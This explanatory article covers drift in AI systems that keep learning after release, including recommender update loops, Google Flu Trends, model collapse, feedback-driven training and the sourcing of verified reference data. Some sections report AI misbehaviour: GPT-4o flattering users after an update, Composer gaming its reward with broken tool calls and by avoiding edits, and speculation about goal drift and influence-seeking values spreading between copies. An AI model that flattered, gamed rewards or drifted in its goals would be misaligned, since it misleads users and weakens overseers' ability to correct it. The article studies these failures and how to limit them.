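# Grounding deployed learning systems in verified outside data to limit model drift

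## Systems that keep learning after release, and what drift means

A deployed learning system is an AI system in real use whose behaviour changes in response to what it encounters, either through changes to its model or through memory that it stores and reads back. For example, an advertising recommender might retrain on the last hour's clicks, and a chatbot might keep notes on a user from week to week. Such a system can improve with use, but it can also move away from the behaviour its developers tested. This is called drift, a change over time in how well a system fits its task or its intended behaviour, because either the world or the system changed.

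One way to limit drift is to tie the system to reference data, meaning examples whose correct answers come from an outside source trusted for that purpose. The answers might be laboratory results for a diagnostic model, or decisions that senior caseworkers have checked for a model that sorts benefit claims.

### From output to update

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, splits the training of a general-purpose model into two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model for weeks or months on an enormous and varied body of text, images or audio. In post-training, they refine it for particular uses.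 Fine-tuning, one such technique, is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A model is also only part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. The system can therefore change even if the models' weights don't.

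After release, the data for further learning comes from use. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) represents one logged interaction with a language model as a triple $(x, y, u)$: the user's task $x$, the model's response $y$, and the user's next message $u$, which may contain a correction. With $u$ in context, the model can often improve its answer, but the improvement disappears once the correction is no longer in context. Keeping the improvement requires a lasting change, which is difficult because a single message may justify several changes that apply only under certain conditions, or no lasting change at all.

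Recommender systems have run the whole cycle for years. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CS3* for live advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The system shows items to users and waits for a set period to record their reactions, which supply the labels (the "right answers") for training. The logs go straight into training, and the company periodically copies the new weights to the machines that serve users. Each cycle usually takes less than an hour, often about 30 minutes. Users can only react to what the system showed them, so its outputs shape the data it learns from next, creating a feedback loop.

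Operators accept this arrangement for practical reasons. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) cites industry studies in which delaying updates by five minutes measurably worsened recommendations. Factories change more slowly, but their models also need updating. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, with too much sensor data to keep and retrain on in full. Methods built to learn new configurations without losing the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

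### Where the learning is kept

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where new information goes and how long it lasts. The lowest category is the frozen system, which carries nothing from one query to the next. An example is a language model that answers unconnected questions through a programming interface, and this is still a common way to use language models.

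The first level of learning happens within a session. If a user asks a chatbot for British spelling, it uses British spelling for the rest of the conversation because the request stays in the context window, the text the model takes as input. The request doesn't carry over to a new session. Nearly every chatbot works this way. At the second level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, as ChatGPT does with its memory feature. This is also widely used, and neither level changes the model's weights.

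At the third level, the weights change in response to experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this as active research, which is fair for general-purpose models that adapt on their own but too cautious for AI in general, since Kuaishou's recommender already works this way. Some language models are also updated from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor has shipped weights trained this way as often as every five hours. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider because these don't adapt continuously and autonomously. That distinction is less sharp for drift, because a provider that trains its next version on six months of user feedback is also changing the weights in response to use, only more slowly.

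The levels share a simple formal description. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its stored memories and its weights. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from a probability distribution

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

In a frozen system $z$ never changes, so the same question always draws from the same distribution of answers. In the others $z$ depends on what has happened so far, so two users of the same product can ask the same question and have different chances of getting a good answer. A safety test describes the system in the state it was in when tested, and the testers have to show that the results apply to later states.

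The levels differ most in how easily people can undo a mistake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant. An engineer can delete a harmful document that the assistant retrieves, but if the harmful pattern is in the model's weights, no reliable method exists for removing only that pattern. The engineer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

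### Two kinds of drift

A model that stays the same after release can still lose accuracy when the world changes. Suppose a clinic uses a flu model that is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children. If one patient in ten is a child, its overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 70 = 92.5\%$. If a school outbreak then raises the share of children to half, accuracy falls to 82.5%. This kind of change in the mix of inputs is called data drift. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes it from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. For example, if 60 of every 100 patients with a fever and a cough have flu in January but only 10 do in July, a model that still gives such patients a 60% chance of flu in July is 50 percentage points too high, even though the symptoms are the same.

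A model can also drift when the world it works in stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses an assistant that should pass a claim to a caseworker whenever the applicant's documents conflict. The office keeps 1,000 test claims, 200 of them with conflicting documents. At release, the assistant refers 190 of those 200. Applicants dislike referrals and rate them poorly, and the assistant learns from the ratings. After ten updates, it refers only 150 of the same 200 claims, although the rules have not changed.

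*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a plain measure of this second kind:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$ (answer, abstain, pass to a person). $D$ is the share of requests on which two successive versions part ways. If each of the ten updates turned four referrals into answers, $D$ was 0.4% every time, a figure that few people would investigate. Compared with the release version, the tenth update differs on 4% of all claims and on a fifth of the ones that matter. So slow drift can hide in a series of comparisons between neighbours, and it shows up against a fixed point. A difference is also no proof of harm, as *RADE* notes, since an update may have corrected an error. And in the clinic $D$ would be exactly zero throughout, because that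 model never changed.

The remedies differ for the same reason. The clinic needs fresh data from recent patients with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, and pulling its model back towards the January version would only preserve the error. The benefits office needs an anchor, which is something fixed from outside that pulls an updated model back, such as the 200 claims with their settled answers or a trusted earlier version of the model. More ratings from applicants would push the assistant further in the same direction. A system that learns in a changing world has both problems at once, and a fall in accuracy does not by itself show which one caused it. Anchors also go out of date. If the law on conflicting documents changed, the 200 old answers would hold the assistant to the old law until somebody revised them.

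An organisation that rents its model can suffer the second kind of drift even if its own system does no learning. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind an unchanged name. One comparison it cites found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently in June 2023 than in March, though the provider never disclosed when or how it had updated them. Another found that GPT-3.5 was largely consistent across versions when tested for 18 biases in managerial decisions, so stability on one task is weak evidence that a model will be stable on others.

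The programme must also decide which changes count as drift and which as improvement. A programme is the organised service in which the system is used, such as a hospital service, a benefits scheme or a software product. A programme-level constraint is a limit on what the system may do or how it may change, set by the programme rather than learned by the model. For example, the benefits office could rule that the assistant must never close a claim with conflicting documents, even if closing it would earn higher ratings. An administrator is a person with the duty and authority to watch, restrict, update or stop the system within the programme.

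### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which predates chatbots, is the best-known case of a model that failed to keep up with a changing world. It used the volume of certain searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for influenza-like illness. The official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrives one to three weeks late, and this label delay made a same-week estimate attractive. Google's engineers chose the search terms that best matched past CDC figures, picking from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points. With so many candidates and so few data points, some terms will match by chance, and the engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which also peaks in winter. The model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. Google revised it that year and then left it mostly unchanged until October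 2013.

From August 2011 to September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2012–13 season they reached more than double the official figure. CDC data three weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels. A media panic may explain part of that winter's error, but it is unlikely to explain two years of overestimates. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and by February 2012 it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could increase the number of flu searches without more people being ill. If they did, this was concept drift that Google itself helped cause.

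Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a method that returns to the official counts every week. Its core is one equation:

$$\hat{y}_t = \mu + \left(\alpha_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_{52}\, y_{t-52}\right) + \left(\beta_1 X_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_{100}\, X_{100,t}\right).$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the estimate of this week's flu level (on a transformed scale), $y_{t-1}$ to $y_{t-52}$ are the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks, and $X_{1,t}$ to $X_{100,t}$ are this week's search volumes for 100 terms. The model learns the constant $\mu$ and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which ARGO refits each week on the latest 104 weeks of CDC figures. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, leaving an average of 14 of the 100 search terms in use each week. When a term stops tracking illness, the next CDC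 reports show the error, and refitting can reduce that term's weight.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods by root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. The table divides each method's error by the error from repeating last week's CDC figure, so a value above 1 is worse than using no model.

| Method | March 2009 – July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
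|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.216 | 0.773 | 4.451 | 0.700 |
| Last three CDC figures only | 0.957 | 0.813 | 1.191 | 0.928 |
| Google Flu Trends plus last three CDC figures | 0.912 | 0.580 | 1.279 | 0.906 |
| ARGO | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.687 | 0.438 |

Over the whole period, this works out to an error of about 0.77 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.21 for ARGO. In the middle rows, adding recent CDC figures to Google's estimate and refitting the combination over a moving two-year window removed more than half of the error. But the result was barely better than using the CDC figures alone, so Google's estimate added little information. The error fell further with a model that also used a year of flu history and weighed each search term separately.

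The test was retrospective, but the model used only data from before each estimate, and its accuracy hardly changed when Yang and colleagues used the CDC's first, unrevised figures. At the start of the 2009 pandemic, ARGO's estimate was too low because of its seasonal history, but it recovered a week later by giving more weight to the search data. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four.

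Google ended its service in 2015. Other researchers extended the weekly recalibration to eight Latin American countries in *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (2019) and to individual US states in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (2021). COVID-19 was harder to track because, as *Learning from pandemics* (2026) points out, it had no existing network of reporting doctors and no long record to train on, and testing and reporting practices kept changing. A model that recalibrated on COVID-19 case counts would have followed changes in testing as well as changes in the disease.

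## How learning from deployment pulls a model off course

Google Flu Trends lost accuracy because people's searches changed while the model stayed mostly the same. A system that keeps learning can also go wrong even when the world doesn't change, because it helps produce the data it learns from. It may train on text it generated, or on users' reactions to that text. Training on new data from any source can also damage behaviour the system learned earlier.

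### Training on its own outputs

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If they reweight the die to match those ten rolls, the chance of a 2 becomes zero, and no later roll can restore it. Similarly, a model that trains on its own text or images is fitted to a finite sample, including its gaps. Rare cases disappear first. If one patient record in 100 involves an unusual drug reaction, a sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing none.

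The loss is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has only a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ (its spread). In each round, draw $n$ values from the current curve, fit a new curve to them and discard the old one. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the sample most probable:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

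The sample's own mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the values are on average closer to it than to the true mean. The estimated variance therefore comes out slightly too small, by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. Over $k$ rounds the factors multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2.$$

With $n = 100$, each round costs 1% of the expected variance, and after 100 rounds about 37% remains.

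Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant while the variance in every run still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% gives $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so the variance in a typical run gradually shrinks, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. With $n = 100$, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so collapse is slow for a model that trains on millions of examples.

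The mean of the curve also moves, because each refit adds a small random error that nothing in the procedure corrects. With the unbiased estimate and $n = 100$, the mean is typically about one original standard deviation from where it started after 100 rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this movement of the mean, more than the lost variance, explains a well-known proof that the fitted curve can end up arbitrarily far from the original.

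That proof comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which drew wide attention to the problem under the name model collapse. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Besides sampling error, it lists two other causes: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training method may fail to find the best fit.

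Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. As Schaeffer and colleagues read the results, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When the experimenters kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also began to include passages that the first model would never have produced.

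How fast this happens in newer language models depends partly on a software setting. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations, each time on 2,100 of its own texts. In one run, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. In another it ended at 0.95, and the only difference was the seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices. The first run reused one seed in every generation, and the serving software applied the same random draws to every text in a batch. Those draws favoured certain words at certain positions in thousands of unrelated texts. Training on these texts made the words more likely, and the same draws favoured them again in the next generation.

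When each text had its own seed, five of eight models drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although their diversity scores stayed high. Some of the rapid collapse in earlier experiments may therefore be an artefact of sampling software that reused seeds, and Liu and Han found signs of this fault in the published data of one other study. The fault can also do lasting damage. After three generations with a repeated seed, the model still opened 46% of its texts with the same phrase when each text was given its own seed.

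Image models can fail in a different way, by copying their training images instead of making new ones. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider shrinking variance too slow to matter much in practice. They trained an image generator on 32,768 small photographs, then trained each new generator from scratch on the previous one's output. The early generators made new pictures, but within several rounds the later ones could only copy their training images. The generated pictures had become tightly clustered, which made them easier to memorise.

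Quality is easier to measure in programming, since code either solves a problem or doesn't. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models for five rounds on 5,000 of the models' own programs per round. They compared training on unreviewed code, on code that passed a fixed outside check (such as whether it compiled), and on code that the model itself scored highly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved per attempt on HumanEval+, a standard programming test. For each kind of review, it shows the version with the best final result.

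| Model | Start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended well below its starting point. Self-review's apparent advantage for three of the four models didn't hold up. On a second test, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 7.1% with self-review, 8.2% with no review and 12.7% with the compile check. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs it had accepted through self-review ran successfully, compared with 33.4% when it accepted everything and 89.8% with the compile check. The model's scores for its own code can rise while the code gets worse, which Song and colleagues call a rubber stamp. The compile check kept most of the code runnable, but a program can run and still give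 the wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the more alarming accounts of model collapse. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of the term, so two groups could disagree about whether the same graph showed collapse. Many of the worst predictions also assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round, which large AI companies have no reason to do. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove for the normal distribution that estimates converge on the truth if old data accumulate and a fixed share of the new data, however small, is real. Convergence can be very slow when most new data are synthetic.

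The objection is convincing for models trained on the whole web, but weaker for a deployed system that trains on its latest logs and discards the rest. The pessimistic studies assume that old data is deleted in much the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat, and in a hospital or a benefits office, those are often the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

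### Learning from users' reactions

User reactions bring in information from outside the model, but they measure whether someone liked an answer, not whether it was right. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, often through flattery or agreement. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It raised concerns about mental health, especially because many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

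OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A hypothetical calculation shows how that can happen without any change to the primary signal itself. Let $w$ be the weight on user ratings:

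$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}.$$

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the user score has weight $w = 0.2$, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. At $w = 0.5$ the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely. The two answers tie at $w = 0.375$, so a modest change in $w$ can reverse which behaviour the training rewards.

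Before release, the update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But no test required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's written rules for model behaviour discourage it. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, such ratings can push a model towards flattery in training and then make it look successful in the test.

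Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

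The case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment. A controlled experiment supports part of the account. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for a warmer tone raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the user's message also stated a belief. Training for a friendlier manner, which users may well reward, can therefore make a model less accurate.

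Cursor's five-hour training loop is much faster. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how the company trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' work with the current version, converts their reactions into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if it does well. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the training data come from the version it is about to update, and the rewards reflect what that version does. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

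In an A/B test, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they were measured partly by what users did with the code, which is harder to inflate with flattery than a rating.

The same loop also rewarded unwanted behaviour. Composer works by calling tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns +1, failure earns -1 and the model has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns an average of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A broken call earns zero because the example is discarded, so training favours it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

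The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid penalties by not writing code. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function stopped the trend, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

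Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such gaming more common but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish, so they complain when a trick gets in their way, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

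Users are good at exposing failures that frustrate them, such as an assistant that won't edit code, but much worse at exposing failures that please them or that appear only later. Early users of the GPT-4o update did not treat its flattery as a bug, and their approval helped get it released. The problem became plain only over the weekend after the full release. Similarly, an edit that introduces a security flaw may stay in the code for months and count as a success the whole time. Even in Cursor's own example, it was a chart of editing rates that revealed the drop. Faster updates increase the risk. OpenAI needed about two days after full release to recognise its problem, and a five-hour cycle could produce nine further versions in that time.

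### Losing old behaviour while learning something new

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour during training on something new. It can happen even when every new example is correct, because a neural network stores everything in the same weights. A model with two weights shows how. Let the output be $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose the model has learned $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, so that the input $(1,1)$ correctly gives 2. Its developers then train it on a new example, in which $(1,0)$ should give 3. Only $w_1$ affects that answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for $(1,1)$.

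The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would have got both right. Training didn't reach them because the new data contained no information about the old task. Replay supplies that information by mixing old examples into the new training.

For a deployed language model, the behaviour at risk includes refusing dangerous requests and admitting ignorance. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how such behaviour changes when a model learns an unrelated skill. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on either mathematics problems or programming tasks. The models had already gone through alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. The researchers then tested them on 15 aspects of behaviour, such as truthfulness, bias, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction.

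The study compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the model's own answer is correct. It made 60 comparisons for each method, covering 15 aspects for each of four models. In the table, a result counts as changed only if a statistical test could place it outside a margin of five percentage points, and as unchanged only if a test could place it inside that margin.

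| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Changed | 18 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning on example answers shifted some measures substantially, from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. The largest effects were in safety and in controllability, which covers attitudes to correction, shutdown and power. Gains and losses were about equally common, so an average that let them cancel out would have hidden most of the changes. Reinforcement learning produced three clear changes, all in the largest model, including a large increase in invented facts.

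Elcock and colleagues also tested the models at intervals during training. One model's score for following explicit instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first check and by 11.8 at the end. Some models became more sycophantic early on and then partly recovered, but the models' internal representations kept moving away from where they started. Stopping early is unlikely to fully solve the problem, because much of the damage can occur before the model has learned its new task. At its strongest setting, a penalty for departing from the original model roughly halved the average change, but it reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

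The good result for reinforcement learning does not apply to systems like ChatGPT or Composer. The rewards in this study came from programs that checked mathematical answers or ran code, and thumbs-up ratings provide no comparable check. The training also kept the model close to its starting point. Finally, the study covers only one round of adaptation, while a deployed system may go through hundreds.

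### Whether a model's goals could change

Some researchers worry that a long period of learning could change a system's goals as well as its performance. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen.

One problem is that developers lose control over the training material. Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward bad conduct, but a system that keeps learning after release is in effect trained to do well at whatever job it has. The essay compares this to how people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales may become more manipulative.

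Reflection can also pull a model off course. An assistant trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases in which the two conflict, and may respond by ranking one above the other. Over many such cases, it could replace several separate values with one simpler, broader principle, a process the essay calls value systematization. A system with lasting memory can then carry that principle into every later session. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its expectations about whether a system would reflect on its highest-level goals at all. A system could reason carefully about how to complete a task without asking whether the task is worth doing.

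Finally, if thousands of copies of an assistant share a memory store or weight updates, a value that one of them picks up can reach all the rest. Values that favour gaining influence would spread more easily, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

Most of this is argument by analogy, and no deployed system is known to have changed its goals in this way. The closest measurement in this section comes from Elcock and colleagues, who found that training on mathematics and code can shift how models answer questions about shutdown and power. But those answers are weak evidence about what a system would pursue.

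The essay replies that the danger depends heavily on the form of the updates. It calls an update process bounded if the system cannot move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. Lessons in a text file are easier to undo than changes to the weights, and a monitor can search them for worrying conclusions. The essay predicts that bounded, legible updates will be enough for most work, and expresses hope that companies will not publicly release anything less restricted.

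Such updates also have drawbacks. Text files are easier to copy than weights, so undesirable values could spread more easily in that form. Readable memory may also be inadequate for the hardest work, such as original research in mathematics or medicine. If systems with unrestricted updates turn out to be much more capable, and others release them openly, companies that prefer the safer design will face commercial pressure to abandon it.

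## Where verified data comes from, and how it stays independent of the model

Reference data can limit drift only if it is correct and the system did not influence it. Both conditions are hard to meet. Verified answers from outside the system can arrive late or cost too much to collect in quantity. Once a system is in use, people act on its outputs, which changes the outcomes that would have shown whether it was right.

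### Sources of correct answers

The table gives a rough comparison of the five main sources.

| Source | Accuracy | Delay | Cost per case | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes, such as a repaid loan | High for what happened, though luck and treatment affect it | Days to years | Low | Only cases where the outcome could occur |
| Expert panels | Depends on the experts, who may share the same errors | Days to weeks | High | Almost any case |
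| Official records | Varies with recording rules | Weeks to months | Low | Everyone the service dealt with |
| Physical measurement, such as a blood test | High, with known error rates | Minutes to days | Moderate | Only cases somebody chose to test |
| Program execution | Exact for whatever the tests check | Seconds | Very low | Only tasks a program can check |

Later outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they are subject to label delay, the wait between a prediction and its outcome. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. While its developers waited for the outcomes, they watched leading indicators, which are signs of trouble that can be detected without knowing the true outcomes.

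Delayed labels can also bias retraining. If a patient visits on day 3, the hospital knows immediately, but it can confirm "no visit" only after day 30. Ten days after a prediction, only the patients who came in have final labels. A model trained on those labels would badly overestimate the risk, so the hospital has to wait until 30 days have passed for every patient in the batch.

Outcomes also depend on luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions. A caseworker who approves a claim based on convincing documents has decided well, even if the documents turn out to be forged. If the aim is to teach a system to make good decisions, an expert's judgement of the decision, given what the caseworker knew at the time, may be a better label than the outcome.

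Official records are cheap to obtain but can change for administrative reasons. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks became less reliable over time for delirium and sepsis, whose labels came from hospital discharge codes. The researchers suspect that changes in coding practice were the cause, though they did not test this. Their labels for kidney injury came from laboratory values, which are less likely to shift with policy.

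Expert panels are sometimes the only source of labels. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or another fatal condition intervened. Earlier studies often counted such patients as failures to recover, which largely teaches a model to predict when doctors stop treatment.

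Three to five experts reviewed a summary of each uncertain case and chose one of seven probability ranges for the patient's recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues don't treat these estimates as the truth, and matching them more closely generally made their model less accurate for patients with known outcomes. But known outcomes alone are a poor guide to the other patients. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models with similar accuracy on known cases could differ drastically on cases whose outcomes can't be known.

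### Building and protecting a reference set

The simplest design is a random sample of the cases the system handles in use. If a type of case occurs once in 100, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten, so a programme may pick rare types more often. It then has to record each case's chance of selection and correct for it. If it picks rare cases ten times as often, each should count one tenth as much in an overall average.

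Tests on stored records can misjudge how well a model will perform in live use. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial at a hospital, in which 12 models made predictions about patients in real time without showing them to clinicians. The models generally ranked patients by risk several percentage points worse than they had on stored records. One possible reason is that some data in the hospital's archive were not available at the moment of prediction.

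Each case also needs a record of the date, the source of the answer, the model version in service, and whether anyone acted on the model's output. Organisations often omit the last item, and without it nobody can later tell a false alarm from a correct warning that led someone to prevent the problem. Such records also help when the data change unexpectedly. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sudden drop in visits from younger users, which might come from a marketing campaign, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed. The statistics alone don't show which of these caused the drop.

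Reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable. Suppose a benefits office tests 20 candidate models on the same 1,000 claims, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best model will score about 91.8% on average by luck. The office would release it expecting an improvement that doesn't exist. Similar models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect, but developers increase it when they adjust a model after every test.

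The usual protection is a sealed portion of the cases that developers cannot see and that the office opens only to test a final candidate. After a set number of uses, the office retires those cases and seals new ones. The retired cases can still serve as training data, so most of the extra work is having experts label the replacements.

Test cases should also be more recent than training cases, as new cases will be in real use. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a model on loans from 2015 after training it only on loans from 2012 to 2014. A real lender might need to train on older loans, because many loans issued in 2014 would still have no final outcome at the start of 2015.

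### How much history to keep

Adding older cases makes a reference set larger but less current. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of patients with a fever and a cough have flu. It tests 100 such patients a week, and the true share has been falling by two percentage points a week and is now 40%. The table shows how far the clinic's estimate is likely to be from the current share, in percentage points.

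| Window | Sampling error | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 3 weeks | 2.8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 12 weeks | 1.4 | 11 | 11.1 |

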